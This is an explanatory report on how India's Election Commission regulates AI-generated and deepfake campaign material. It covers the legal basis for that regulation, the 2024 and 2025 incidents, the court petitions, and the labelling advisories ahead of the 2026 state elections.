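# India's disclosure rules for AI-generated election content: the Election Commission and the 2026 state polls

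## Who regulates an Indian election campaign, and with what powers

On 15 March 2026 the Election Commission of India announced elections in Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu, West Bengal and Puducherry in a press note, *General Election to the Legislative Assemblies* (2026). In the same note it told parties, their leaders and their candidates to label any AI-generated or synthetic material they shared on social media while campaigning, which restated earlier instructions. *ECI directs responsible and ethical use of social media platforms* (2024) had required parties since May 2024 to remove fake content within three hours of learning of it. The label wordings ("AI-Generated", "Digitally Enhanced" or "Synthetic Content") date from January 2025, when ThePrint reported them, and the Commission issued similar instructions again in October 2025.

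Each of these earlier texts is an advisory, a written instruction from the Commission to parties. No Indian election statute mentions AI, so the force of an advisory depends on laws written long before AI.

### The five elections

Four of the five places are states. The fifth, Puducherry, is a union territory administered by the central government, but it elects its own assembly. The seat and elector counts below come from the Commission's press note, and the polling dates come from The Week (2026).

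| | Seats | Electors | Polling in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assam | 126 | 25,021,408 | 9 April |
| Kerala | 140 | 27,106,059 | 9 April |
| Puducherry | 30 | 944,539 | 9 April |
| Tamil Nadu | 234 | 56,774,436 | 23 April |
| West Bengal | 294 | 64,561,152 | 23 April (152 seats) and 29 April (142 seats) |
| Total | 824 | 174,407,594 | |

Officials counted the votes on 4 May, though one constituency in West Bengal had to vote again on 21 May. The total of about 174 million electors was provisional, because the Supreme Court had ordered supplementary lists in West Bengal that could still add names.

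Indian sources count in lakh (100,000) and crore (10 million). The Week, for example, put the electorate at 17.4 crore (174 million) and the number of polling stations at 2.19 lakh (219,000). Indian documents also place commas differently, so 25,021,408 is written as 2,50,21,408. Some 2026 sources call Kerala "Keralam". The state broadcaster used that name in News On AIR's *ECI announces poll schedule* (2026) on the same day that the Commission wrote "Kerala".

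### The Commission and Article 324

The Commission is a permanent constitutional body. In March 2026 it had three members: the Chief Election Commissioner, Gyanesh Kumar, and two Election Commissioners, Sukhbir Singh Sandhu and Vivek Joshi. Its powers come from Article 324 of the Constitution of India (Part XV, *Elections*), which gives it the "superintendence, direction and control" of the electoral rolls and of the conduct of all elections to Parliament and the state legislatures.

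The President appoints the Election Commission's members, subject to any law Parliament makes. Parliament can remove the Chief Election Commissioner only by the procedure and on the grounds that apply to a Supreme Court judge. The other commissioners have weaker protection, since the government can remove them on the Chief Election Commissioner's recommendation. The Constitution also obliges the President and the state governors to lend the Commission whatever staff it needs. The Commission itself is small, but this arrangement allowed it to direct nearly 2.5 million election workers in the spring of 2026.

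Article 324 does not list the orders the Commission may give, and it sets no penalties. Parliament makes election law under Article 327. The Supreme Court ruled on the Commission's powers in *Mohinder Singh Gill v. Chief Election Commissioner* on 2 December 1977. According to a summary by the legal site CaseOn, the court called Article 324 a "reservoir of power" that allows the Commission to take the action a situation requires when no statute covers it, but the Commission must follow the statute where Parliament has legislated.

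Legislation clearly does not cover AI in campaigns, and the Commission has acted on that basis, invoking Article 324 for its October 2025 advisory, according to Business Today's *ECI mandates clear labelling of AI-generated content in political campaigns*. This gives it a respectable legal basis for telling parties to label their videos, but punishing a party that ignores the instruction is harder. Creating a criminal offence takes legislation, so the Commission has to enforce an advisory through penalties in other laws or through its direct powers over campaigns. In a Supreme Court judgment reposted by Tax Management India, counsel argued that those direct powers are broad, and that the Commission can use Article 324 to ban a candidate from campaigning and can also remove a party's "star campaigners", the leading speakers whom a party names to the Commission. This was counsel's argument,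 not a ruling by the court.

Article 329(b) allows a challenge to an election only through an election petition, a lawsuit that a High Court hears after the result. In *Gill*, the Supreme Court took this to mean that a dissatisfied candidate has to wait until the election is over, so that litigation cannot interrupt the voting. A candidate who believes a fake video is losing them votes can ask officials to act against it, but cannot expect a judge to stop the poll.

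### The Model Code of Conduct

The Commission exercises most of its day-to-day authority over a campaign through the Model Code of Conduct, a set of rules for parties, candidates and governments. Parliament has never enacted the Code, so breaking it is not an offence in itself. Some of what it forbids is also illegal under statute, and prosecutors must then use the statute. For the rest, the Commission enforces the Code with its own powers and with the embarrassment that a public reprimand causes during a campaign.

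The Code takes effect as soon as the Commission announces the schedule. In 2026 it applied to all parties and candidates, to the governments of the five places, and to the central government, though only for its announcements and policy decisions that concerned those places. Much of the Code is meant to stop ministers from using public office to win votes. Two days after the schedule announcement, the Central Bureau of Communication (2026), which places the central government's publicity, told newspapers, broadcasters and outdoor advertisers to stop its current campaigns in the five places immediately and take the messages down.

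Two other features of the Code matter more for synthetic content. First, parties are not supposed to attack rivals with unverified allegations or appeal to communal feeling, and a deepfake (synthetic content that realistically shows a person saying or doing something they did not) can easily be used for both. Second, the Commission applies the Code to whatever parties and candidates post online. But in its March press note, the Commission only "requests" parties to make sure that their supporters avoid hate speech and fake news. This leaves a considerable gap, because much campaign material reaches voters from accounts with no declared link to a party.

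The Code's starting date leaves a second gap. Shortly before the announcement, West Bengal's Chief Minister, Mamata Banerjee, declared a rise in the dearness allowance, a cost-of-living payment to public employees. Asked about it by reporters, Kumar said that whatever a government did before the Code took effect was its own prerogative. The Week reports that he said the same about speeches and political conduct in general. By that reasoning, a deepfake that a party posted on 14 March fell outside the Code, though it may have broken other laws.

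The Code lapses when the election is complete. The Commission's *Over Rs. 1400 crores worth of illicit inducements seized* (2026), a press note of 7 May, lifted it after less than eight weeks everywhere except the West Bengal constituency of Falta. Falta held a repoll on 21 May, according to the Commission's *Index Cards and Statistical Reports published on ECINET* (2026).

### False statements and the silence period

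The Representation of the People Act 1951 is the main statute on the conduct of elections. Two of its sections can apply to fake videos, though Parliament did not write them for that purpose.

Section 123 lists "corrupt practices", for which a High Court can void a winner's election. One of them is publishing a false statement of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct. The publisher must be a candidate, a candidate's agent, or someone acting with the consent of the candidate or the election agent. The publisher must also have believed the statement false or not believed it true, and the statement must be reasonably calculated to harm the other candidate's chances. A fabricated confession to bribery would probably qualify if a rival's campaign released it, but a fake about a party's policies probably would not, because it doesn't concern anyone's personal character. Since the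 remedy is an election petition, the section can't be used to take a video offline before people vote.

Section 126 creates the "silence period", the 48 hours that end at the hour fixed for the close of polling. During that time it is an offence to display election matter in the polling area by cinematograph, television or "similar apparatus". Election matter means anything intended or calculated to influence the result. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, a fine, or both. The offence depends on when the material is shown, regardless of whether it is honest or properly labelled, so a deepfake shown three days before the vote does not break section 126.

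The section does not mention social media, but the Commission reads it broadly. In its press note of 19 April, *General Elections and bye-elections 2026* (2026), it told television, radio, print and social media to observe the silence period. A court might well agree that a phone is "similar apparatus" to a television, but the wording does not settle the point, and Parliament has not changed it since a committee reviewed the section for the Commission in 2019. The Commission also required advance approval of political advertisements in newspapers on polling day and the day before, according to LatestLY's *Assembly Elections and Bye-Elections 2026* (2026).

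Voting in phases weakens the silence period further. From the evening of 21 April, 152 West Bengal constituencies were in their silence period while the other 142 had six more days of campaigning. A video made for voters in the second group could also reach voters in the first. The Commission advised parties not to appeal for support, directly or indirectly, in constituencies already in their silence period, and asked senior politicians to avoid press conferences and interviews on election matters during those hours.

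### Who acts on a suspect video

A Chief Electoral Officer runs the election in each state under the Commission, with District Election Officers below. The law treats the officials and police who work on an election as on loan to the Commission, which can discipline them. *General Elections to the Puducherry Legislative Assembly, 2026* (2026) announced that Puducherry's Chief Electoral Officer had set up a round-the-clock social media monitoring cell and a telephone line, 1950, for complaints. The note did not mention AI labels.

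Media certification committees, one for each district and one for each state, approve political advertisements before they run. They cover television, radio, cinemas, public screens, bulk text and voice messages, websites and social media. The committees also monitor social media posts during the campaign, but ordinary posts don't need advance approval, so the committees see them only after they are published.

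The State IT Nodal Officer, who acts on unlawful posts under the Information Technology Act, is the most important official for dealing with online fakes. On the day of the announcement, Kumar told reporters that these officers would monitor deepfakes in every state and would have content taken down or file police cases where necessary, as The Morung Express reported in *CEC Gyanesh Kumar warns of tough action against misuse of AI* (2026). The platforms remove the content, and in February 2026 the government cut their deadline for complying with an official request from 36 hours to three, according to DW.

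Suppose that on 18 April a voter in Chennai, the capital of Tamil Nadu, receives a clip in which a local candidate seems to confess to taking bribes. She suspects a deepfake. The reporting route the Commission advertises most is cVIGIL, its app for breaches of the Model Code. She uploads the evidence, the app adds the time and her location, and a flying squad (a mobile enforcement team) goes to the spot. The whole process is meant to take no more than 100 minutes. More than 5,000 such squads worked in the 2026 elections, according to Babushahi's *ECI issues strict MCC directions for 2026 Assembly Elections in five states/UTs* (2026). This design suits an illegal banner or a man handing out cash, but a clip on a phone gives the squad no location to visit, and the complaint is of little use until it reaches the State IT Nodal Officer. She could also ring 1950, write to the Commission's online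 grievance portal, or go to the police.

The nodal officer then has to decide what is wrong with the clip. In its April press note, the Commission said these officers were acting on posts that breached the Code, threatened law and order, or spread false stories about the polling process or the officials who run it. It did not list a missing AI label as a separate ground. A fabricated confession would probably breach the Code if a party or candidate had posted it.

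If the clip is on the official account of a party, leader or candidate, the Commission's advisories require the party to remove it within three hours of notice. If it is on anyone else's account, the officer turns to the platform, which also has three hours to remove it.

Removal is one of several possible outcomes. The officer can have the police register a first information report (FIR), which opens a criminal investigation but is not a finding of guilt. The investigation may outlast the campaign by years. Officials can also publish a clarification or rebuttal and leave the clip up, or they may conclude that the recording is genuine.

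If the clip is still circulating on the evening of 21 April, section 126 also applies, at least on the Commission's reading. After the count on 4 May the candidate, having lost, can file an election petition under section 123. The petition has to show that the winner, an agent, or someone acting with their consent published the clip. If it came from an anonymous account that has since disappeared, the petitioner will have very little evidence of this.

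## 2024: AI in the general election and the first three-hour removal rule

The Commission issued its first instructions on deepfakes partway through the 2024 general election, in which India elected the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, in seven phases between 19 April and 1 June. More than 968 million people could vote, and parties reportedly spent about $50 million on authorised AI-generated content, according to New Lines Magazine's *AI and Deepfakes Played a Big Role in India’s Elections* (2024). Journalists and fact-checkers found much less deceptive video than they had prepared for, although campaigns used AI for many other purposes.

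### How campaigns used AI

In Tamil Nadu, M. Karunanidhi, a former Chief Minister who died in 2018, appeared at several events as a digital avatar. Campaigners also used AI to recreate his rival J. Jayalalithaa, who died in 2016. Voters knew that both were dead, so they were unlikely to mistake the avatars for recordings, but the campaigns still gained the authority of two leaders who could no longer object. In West Bengal, the Communist Party of India (Marxist) released an AI-generated video of Buddhadeb Bhattacharjee, a former Chief Minister who was 80 and too ill to appear in public. Because he was alive, a viewer could easily have taken the video for a real appeal.

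Other people made fakes of living public figures without their consent. One video altered a genuine recording of the Bollywood actor Ranveer Singh praising Prime Minister Narendra Modi so that Singh appeared to criticise him. Another altered video made the actor Aamir Khan appear to mock Modi's party, the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP). The Quint's *Election Fact-Check Analysis* records that users passed off both as endorsements of the main opposition party, the Indian National Congress.

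A video of the Home Minister, Amit Shah, caused more trouble. In the original, from a 2023 state campaign, Shah promised to end "reservation", India's system of quotas in public jobs and universities, for Muslims in Telangana. An edited version made him seem to promise to end the quotas for Dalits, tribal communities and other disadvantaged castes, who make up a very large part of the electorate. The BJP and several mainstream news organisations called it a deepfake, but Logically Facts (2024) found that its maker had used simple editing tools. Fact-checkers usually call such a video a "cheapfake" and keep "deepfake" for content made with AI.

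Commercial studios sold campaigns ways to reach more voters. In Sikkim, party workers went door to door asking people to scan a QR code, which played a message from Chief Minister Prem Singh Tamang and let them take a selfie with him. The BJP used an AI tool to let audiences hear Modi's Hindi speeches in regional languages as he spoke. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, whose studio makes authorised translations, chatbots and depictions of dead leaders, told New Lines Magazine that he had turned down 50 to 70 unsavoury requests since the previous year. One client asked him to turn a genuine but damaging video of a candidate into a convincing deepfake to discredit the allegations against the candidate.

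Much of the remaining material was satire. In February 2024 the Congress posted a parody that put Modi's face and cloned voice on a singer performing a song called "Thief", and the BJP replied with a face-swap of the Congress leader Rahul Gandhi. Reactions depended on which politician was shown. According to *Synthetic Media in Elections and Politics in India* (Waghre, 2026), Modi called a synthetic video of himself dancing a "delight", while police in Kolkata threatened people who shared a similar one of Mamata Banerjee. Most of the satire carried no label or disclaimer, according to Archis Chowdhury, a journalist at the fact-checking site BOOM.

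### What the makers wanted

For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues asked some of the people behind this material why they made it. They held 55 interviews with 72 participants, 35 in Taiwan and 37 in India. The Indian fieldwork ran from 3 to 21 June 2024, with a week each in Bangalore, Delhi and Mumbai. The researchers recruited people through existing contacts, then through participants' suggestions. In India they interviewed both "creators", such as political consultants, influencers and advertisers, and "defenders", such as fact-checkers and journalists. In Taiwan they interviewed only defenders, so their evidence about creators' motives comes entirely from India.

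They sorted AI portrayals of politicians by whether the use of AI was obvious or hidden and whether the portrayal was flattering or hostile.

| | AI use obvious | AI use hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | "Soft fakes", such as a candidate's cloned voice singing a popular song | "Auth fakes", such as a speech dubbed into other languages with the candidate's approval |
| Hostile | "Deep roasts", such as opposition leaders' faces swapped into a Bollywood scene | "Deepfakes", such as a speech altered to include a controversial statement |

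In this scheme, only AI content that is both hidden and hostile counts as a deepfake, and participants had seen relatively little of it. Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade people, which they could do without fooling them. Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant, said his team had made an image of a candidate "more cartoony" so that viewers would know it was AI. He said people who agreed with the message did not care whether the image was real.

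Creators also had self-interested reasons to be open. Indian law allows defamation charges, and one influencer said an arrest had made him more careful about his facts. Jadoun put a visible watermark on his work after a scandal over a deepfake of an actress. Balram Vishwakarma, who runs a social media marketing firm, said the industry is so small that nobody would hire him again if he did something shady.

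This is good evidence about people with names and businesses to protect, but much weaker evidence about anonymous accounts, whose owners can delete them and start again, as Daepp and colleagues point out. Their interviewees were largely experts or elites, and professional propagandists have an obvious motive to describe themselves to researchers as scrupulous. The interviews also revealed deceptive uses that didn't involve faking a politician's face. One influencer said that ChatGPT produced more varied captions than hired writers did, which made it harder for fact-checkers to spot a paid campaign on Twitter. The Commission's later label requirements cover images, audio and video, so they would not apply to these captions.

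### How much of the false content was AI

Fact-checkers' records are consistent with the interviews. *2024 Elections Report* (Jacob, 2024) reviews 258 election fact-checks that BOOM published in English, Hindi and Bangla from March to May. Twelve involved AI, including nine voice clones and three deepfakes. In one voice clone, Rahul Gandhi seemed to resign from the Congress. In another, the politician Swati Maliwal seemed to describe an assault to a YouTuber over the phone. Logically Facts counted eight AI cases among 224 fact-checks from February to early June, or about 4%. In both collections, about 43% of the items concerned old or unrelated footage presented as new. The Quint reviewed 110 of its stories and concluded that AI had played no significant part.

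Such percentages describe what fact-checkers chose to examine, not what voters saw. Fact-checkers can also miss cloned speech, which is particularly hard to detect under music or background noise, according to Raina (2024), in *Year of elections*. Raina heads the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which Indian fact-checkers and media organisations set up in March 2024 to examine suspicious clips that the public sends in over WhatsApp. The unit received hundreds of audio and video files, including few full deepfakes but many real videos with synthetic soundtracks.

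Researchers who looked elsewhere also found little AI-generated content. Garimella's *Generative AI and Political Discourse* used data from more than 1,000 WhatsApp groups in rural India and examined over 2,000 viral items, very few of which were AI-generated. This comes closer to measuring what people received, but only in rural groups and only for content that was already popular. A review of 1,536 news articles from January to June 2024, summarised by DGAP, identified 62 separate AI-related cases, counting both helpful and harmful ones. Mayank Vatsa, a professor whose department at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur built a deepfake detector, told BOOM that he had expected to process 50,000 to 100,000 deepfakes in three months but processed 800 to 1,000.

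People disagree about why the number was so low. Vatsa said that good tools existed mainly for English, and that making a convincing fake in Hindi or a regional language took money and skill. Daepp and colleagues put more weight on fear of legal consequences and concern for reputation. Waghre thinks parties lacked the technology and capacity, and doubts that they showed restraint. He notes that 15 organisations and more than 200 people signed an open letter in February 2024 asking Indian parties to promise not to make deceptive synthetic content, and that no party made the promise. If he and Vatsa are even partly right, the 2024 figures should not be read as estimates for 2026, because the tools have improved a great deal since.

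Alarm about deepfakes also gave politicians a new way to disown genuine footage. When a video showed the BJP's Dinesh Yadav blaming unemployment on population growth, he and other BJP leaders dismissed it as a deepfake. Logically Facts compared the video with the original footage and found no manipulation.

### The petition in the Delhi High Court

A BJP delegation led by the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, asked the Commission for "urgent measures" against deepfakes about a week before the Commission acted, according to BOOM's *ECI Cracks Down On Deepfakes, Sets 3-Hour Deadline For Fake Content Removal*. At about the same time, an organisation called Lawyer's Voice asked the Delhi High Court to order the Commission to write guidelines on deepfakes, and to order platforms to take down and block deepfakes of candidates and public figures until the results were out.

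Two judges heard the case on 2 May 2024, with five of the seven phases of voting still to come, as NDTV (2024) reported. Counsel for the petitioner, Jayant Mehta, argued that the existing rules left a huge gap because they allowed 24 hours for action against unlawful content, and a fake could do its damage much sooner. He also proposed that the Commission approve political content on social media in advance, as it already did with political advertisements in print and electronic media. The judges compared this to making a politician ask permission before addressing a rally. They also said that people had always spread rumours about politicians and only the method had changed. Mehta replied that deepfakes were faster and far more vicious.

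The Commission's lawyer said that the videos of Shah, Gandhi, Khan and Singh cited in the petition were already offline, that officials had filed criminal complaints, and that the accounts responsible no longer worked. The judges wanted further action against repeat offenders and thought the public should know their names.

The judges declined to make policy themselves. "You'll have to live with it," they told the petitioner, Lawyer's Voice, because a court could not intervene so late. They told the group to put its case to the Election Commission in writing and asked the Commission to decide by 6 May, leaving the content of the decision to the Commission.

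### The directions of 6 May 2024

The Commission met the deadline by sending a letter to the heads of all recognised national and state parties (reprinted in TaxGuru, 2024). The letter's subject line limits it to the period when the Model Code is in force, and much of the text reminds parties of existing laws.

| Provision cited | Conduct | Consequence given in the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Information Technology Act, section 66C | Fraudulent use of another person's password, electronic signature or other unique identifier | Up to 3 years in prison and a fine of up to 100,000 rupees |
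| Information Technology Act, section 66D | Cheating or impersonation by means of a computer or communication device | Punishable, but no term given |
| Representation of the People Act 1951, section 123(4) | False statement about a candidate's character, conduct or candidature | Corrupt practice |
| Indian Penal Code, section 171G | False statement about a candidate's character, meant to affect the result | Fine |
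| Indian Penal Code, section 465 | Forgery | Up to 2 years, a fine, or both |
| Indian Penal Code, section 469 | Forgery intended to harm a reputation | Up to 3 years and a fine |
| Indian Penal Code, section 505 | Statements promoting hatred between classes | Up to 3 years, a fine, or both |

Several of the nine directions that follow concern campaigning in general. Parties must not spread false information, impersonate others, demean women, use children in campaigns or show cruelty to animals. The ban on false information also covers synthetic content that "reasonably appears to be authentic" and dishonestly deceives its recipient.

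The directions on deepfakes bar parties from using their official accounts to publish deepfake audio or video that breaks existing rules. A party that learns of such a post must remove it immediately, and within three hours at the latest. It must also identify and warn the person in the party who was responsible. It must report to the platform any unlawful information it finds, and any fake accounts that resemble its own. If the material stays up, the party should go to the Grievance Appellate Committee, a government-appointed panel that hears users' appeals against platforms' decisions.

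The Commission did not prohibit AI in campaigns, and it banned only deepfakes that broke some other rule. An avatar of Karunanidhi praising his old party was probably still lawful. The party also did not have to disclose that it was an avatar, because the directions did not require labels on synthetic content. The Commission added a labelling requirement in January 2025.

The Commission's letter also left "notice" undefined, and Waghre points out that it set up no procedure for giving notice. Suppose a party worker posts a deepfake at noon, the candidate it shows emails the party at one o'clock, and nobody at the party opens the email until six. The deadline could be three, four or nine o'clock, depending on whether the party is considered to have notice when the worker posts the deepfake, when the email arrives or when someone reads it. The Commission's documents differ slightly on this.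 In the letter, the three hours run from when a deepfake "comes to the notice" of the party, which could include the party's own discovery. In the accompanying press note, they run from when somebody brings the content to the party's notice. The press note also applied the deadline to a longer list of content, including any false or misleading information, whereas the letter applied it only to deepfakes.

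That difference could have decided a case like the Shah video. The Commission did not define "deepfake" either. If the word meant only AI-made content, the letter's three-hour deadline did not cover the recut speech that had caused much of the alarm, although the general ban on false information did.

The most serious omission was that the Commission set no penalty for missing the deadline. It could refer a forger to the police under the older laws, but the only certain sanction was a party's warning to its own worker. The Indian Express said this "appears to be lacking teeth", according to a summary by Firstpost. The newspaper also asked what "notice" could mean when parties were posting deepfakes on their own official accounts, and noted that the Commission had not mentioned WhatsApp, which had more than 500 million users in India.

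The directions remained in use after the general election. Training slides from the Chief Electoral Officer, Delhi (2024), dated 31 August, repeat their wording.

### The Maharashtra audio clips

The western state of Maharashtra voted for a new assembly on 20 November 2024. Between 10.58 and 11.04 the night before, after the pre-election silence period had begun, the BJP's official X account posted four sets of audio recordings that it presented as leaked conversations. They seemed to show two opposition politicians, Supriya Sule and Nana Patole, turning stolen bitcoin into cash for their campaign. Sule was a member of Parliament for a faction of the Nationalist Congress Party (NCP), and Patole headed the Congress in the state. A former police officer, Ravindranath Patil, had made the same allegation. In the recording attributed to Sule, a woman asks for cash in exchange for bitcoin and says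 that her side will deal with any investigation once it is in power.

BOOM (2024) ran the clips through TrueMedia's detector, which found substantial evidence of AI in three of them. The fourth, attributed to Patole, lasted only five seconds, and the detector found little sign of manipulation. BOOM also compared the voices attributed to Sule, Patole and a police officer, Amitabh Gupta, with published interviews, and none matched.

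The Deepfakes Analysis Unit used four detection tools and reached the same result on the same three clips. *Audio clips of Sule & Patole shared by BJP likely AI-generated* (Baruah, 2024) reported that one tool's five classifiers put the probability that the Sule recording was AI-generated between 77.7% and 100%. The unit thought the tools might have failed on the Patole clip because it was so short and because they had little training in Marathi, the state's main language. The Quint's *BJP Shares AI Audio Clips of Amitabh Gupta, Sule, Patole* went further and called all four clips artificial. Oneindia's *AI Voice Cloning Suspected In Leaked Audio Clips Involving Supriya Sule* reported that Hiya, an American voice-analysis company, found "strong indications" of voice cloning in the clips of Sule, Gupta and the auditor they were supposedly talking to.

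These checks are less independent than they seem. BOOM and Logically Facts both belong to the alliance behind the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, and the unit used tools from TrueMedia and Hiya. Still, several detectors and a comparison with real speech agree on three of the clips, which makes a strong case. For the Patole clip, the evidence is mainly the mismatch between the voices. The checks don't settle whether anyone misused bitcoin, which was a separate question for investigators.

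The BJP stood by the recordings. The Week (2024) reported that its spokesperson Sudhanshu Trivedi asked Sule five questions, including whether the voices were hers. She denied the allegations, said that anyone could check the voice, and sent Trivedi a criminal defamation notice. Patole joked that even Modi would recognise his real voice. Sule's cousin Ajit Pawar, who led the rival NCP faction allied with the BJP, said he recognised her voice in the clips. Another BJP leader, Vinod Tawde, asked the Commission to take immediate action against Sule and Patole based on the recordings, according to The Free Press Journal (2024). When Scroll covered the fact-checkers' findings, the BJP had not responded to the charge that the clips were AI-generated.

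The clips were a clear test of the May directions. The Model Code was in force, a recognised national party had posted the clips on its official account, and they accused named opponents of a crime. The Commission also knew about them, because Sule and the state Congress had both complained to it. Lokmat Times (2024) was reporting the Congress complaint at 12.20 a.m. on polling day. But a complaint to the Commission is not necessarily notice to the party. Because the directions did not define notice, the BJP could at least argue that it had received none, since nobody had proved to it that the recordings were fake.

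The Commission doesn't seem to have required the BJP to make that argument. The fact-checking site Alt News had already criticised the Commission's reluctance to act against BJP violations during the general election. In January 2026, Waghre found no public evidence that the Commission had acted on the Maharashtra clips, and no direct reference to them in its later advisories. The posts were still on the BJP's account fourteen months after the Maharashtra vote.

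## 2025: from a request to label to a measured standard

On 16 January 2025, eight weeks after the Maharashtra vote, the Commission asked parties to label AI-generated campaign material, which it had not done in its 2024 directions. In October it set a minimum size for the label. Between the two instructions, AI videos from the Congress in Bihar and the BJP in Assam caused disputes that labels could do little to settle.

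### The January advisory

Delhi was about to elect a new assembly, and the BJP had accused its main opponent there, the Aam Aadmi Party (AAP), of using AI-edited content against Modi, Shah and other BJP leaders. BOOM's *ECI Mandates Labels for AI-Generated Campaign Content* reports that the BJP had gone to the police several times and that AAP dismissed the complaints as politically driven. Shemin Joy of the Deccan Herald reported that Delhi Police had registered a case over AAP's videos of Modi and Shah only days before the Commission wrote to the parties.

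Anuj Chandak, a joint director at the Commission, sent the letter to the heads of all recognised national and state parties. Deccan Chronicle's *ECI asks parties to adhere to advisory on labeling synthetic, AI content* reported most of its contents. Chandak wrote that AI could now produce highly convincing images, video and audio that could influence voters' opinions and trust. He said labels would keep voters informed about what parties, candidates and star campaigners were sending them.

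The Commission asked parties to clearly label any image, video, audio "or other materials" that AI had generated or significantly altered, using the words "AI-Generated", "Digitally Enhanced" or "Synthetic Content". It also asked them to put disclaimers in campaign advertisements and promotional content that used synthetic material, whether online or elsewhere. It did not explain how a disclaimer differed from a label, so a party that put an AI-generated crowd in a newspaper advertisement could reasonably have thought that one notice met both requests.

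The advisory was mildly worded. In the passage that Storyboard18's *Election Commission's advisory to political parties* (2025) reproduced, the Commission "advises" parties to label their content, but sets no size for the label and no penalty for leaving it out. Waghre points out that the advisory also mentioned no violations by parties, although several were already public.

### The Congress's video of Modi's mother

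The Congress's Bihar unit followed the labelling request, but the Patna High Court still ordered Congress to take the video down. The unit had posted the 36-second clip on its official X account on 10 September 2025. In it, Modi dreams of his mother, Heeraben, who died in December 2022, and she criticises him over his politics in Bihar. The clip carried the words "AI GENERATED", according to Mishra (2025), in *Patna HC orders Congress to take down AI-generated video*.

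Few viewers can have mistaken the video for a real recording. The BJP complained that it was disrespectful, and the Congress denied disrespecting Heeraben Modi anywhere in it, as NDTV's *Remove PM Modi's Mother's AI Video, Patna High Court Tells Congress* (2025) reported. On 13 September Delhi Police registered an FIR on a complaint by Sanket Gupta, who ran the BJP's election cell in Delhi. BOOM's *FIR Filed Against Congress for AI Clip on PM Modi, Late Mother* lists the charges as forgery, use of forged records, intentional insult, defamation and criminal conspiracy. The police named no suspects.

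Meanwhile a lawyer, Vivekanand Singh, petitioned the High Court in Patna, Bihar's capital. He called the video defamatory and argued that it broke the Representation of the People Act's restraints on parties, according to The Pioneer's *Patna HC directs Congress to remove AI-generated PM video* (2025). On 17 September, a week after the Congress had posted the video, two judges ordered a halt to its circulation until further notice. Panchbhai's *Patna HC Directs Facebook, X, YouTube to Take Down AI-Generated Video* reported that the order also applied to Meta, Google and X.

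The judges based their interim order on the Constitution. SCC Online's *AI generated video of PM Modi* (2025) summarises their view that "humiliating a sizeable class of persons" was, at first sight, unacceptable in a constitutional democracy. The video was about one woman and her son, so it is unclear which class of persons it humiliated. The judges also referred to the rights to equality and to life, which Indian courts read as including dignity and reputation, and to the reasonable restrictions the Constitution permits on free speech. They left these points for further examination and set the next hearing for 15 October.

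The label made no difference to the reported reasoning, understandably, because disclosing that a scene is artificial does not address a complaint that it is degrading. A party could therefore follow the January advisory and still face a police case and a court order within seven days. The Patna judges were also much readier to intervene than the Delhi High Court had been in May 2024. Their task was easier in that they had a single video to consider and voting was still weeks away.

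### The BJP's video of Assam

Five days after the Congress posted its video, the BJP's Assam unit posted a 31-second AI-generated video called "Assam without BJP". According to Alt News, it shows Muslim "infiltrators" entering the state and taking government land, men in skullcaps chopping beef by the roadside, and Muslim crowds filling the airport, the zoo and the tea estates. It ends with a warning of a 90% Muslim population and a call for viewers to choose their vote carefully. The video attacked the Congress and its leader in the state, Gaurav Gogoi, and had nearly 5 million views by the time Alt News wrote about it.

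Alt News also examined 100 posts that the same account had published between 1 and 12 September, before this video appeared. It classed nearly 40% as communal, meaning they targeted a religious community, and found that these posts often drew the most views. The classification is Alt News's own and covers less than two weeks of one account, so it is weak evidence about the BJP's posts elsewhere, but it does show that the September video was not an isolated lapse by somebody on the social media team.

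Piyush Hazarika, a BJP leader in the state, replied that the video was about illegal immigration, and that critics who called it Islamophobic were treating all Muslims as illegal immigrants. The Congress complained to the police. According to SabrangIndia's *Manufactured Realities*, the complaint named the state BJP president, Dilip Saikia, and the party's state social media convener, and alleged incitement, promotion of enmity between groups and violation of the Model Code. The Model Code charge was weak for the assembly election, because the Commission did not bring the Code into force for that election until the following March.

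The Congress also appealed publicly to the Commission. Its spokesperson Supriya Shrinate asked whether Gyanesh Kumar would remain a "mute spectator", according to Scroll's *Congress accuses Assam BJP of ‘spreading venom’ through AI-generated video* (2025). The Wire (2025) noted that the Commission had not responded, and that appeals to religion are a corrupt practice under the Representation of the People Act. That law offered no immediate remedy because the election was still months away.

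Anjana Prakash, a former High Court judge, and Qurban Ali, a journalist, asked the Supreme Court to have the video taken down. Two judges issued notice on their application on 7 October, according to Jain (2025), in *Supreme Court Issues Notice On Plea To Take-Down BJP Assam Unit's AI-Video*. The notice required the other side to respond but did not order removal. Verdictum's *Supreme Court Agrees To Hear Plea Seeking Take Down Of Video* (2025) reported that the judges set the next hearing for 28 October. By 9 October the post was gone from the BJP's account, more than three weeks after it appeared.

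A label would have changed little here either. The BJP didn't need viewers to believe the footage was real, because it presented the scenes as a future that voters could prevent. Waghre found that few, if any, of the hostile AI posts from official BJP accounts in 2025 followed the labelling guidelines, but he thought their content mattered more.

### The October advisory

Bihar was to vote on 6 and 11 November. On 9 October the Commission reminded parties there to label synthetic content and said it was keeping a "strict watch" on social media, according to Onmanorama (2025). Parties kept complaining about each other's AI content, and on 24 October the Commission issued a much more detailed advisory. The IT ministry had published draft rules for platforms two days earlier, and Joy (2025), in *Contaminating level-playing field*, noted that some of the advisory's provisions mirrored the draft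 rules.

The Commission gave its reasons in stronger language than in January. It wrote that "hyper-realistic" synthetic content, including depictions of political leaders making sensitive statements, was "contaminating the level-playing field" and could "masquerade as the truth". It also used "shall" in its new instructions, whereas in the January letter it had advised and urged.

| | January 2025 | October 2025 |
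|---|---|---|
| Who should comply | Parties, leaders, candidates, star campaigners | Recognised parties, candidates, campaign representatives |
| What needs a label | Images, video, audio and "other materials" that AI generated or significantly altered | "Synthetically generated or AI-altered" images, audio and video used for campaigning |
| Size of label | "Prominent" | At least 10% of the visible area, or the first 10% of an audio clip |
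| Position on video | Not fixed | Top of the screen |
| Maker's name | Not required | In the metadata or caption |
| A person's likeness | No separate rule | No unlawful and misleading use without consent |
| Removal | No new rule | Within three hours, from official party handles |
| Records | Not required | Creator details and timestamps, for the Commission on request |

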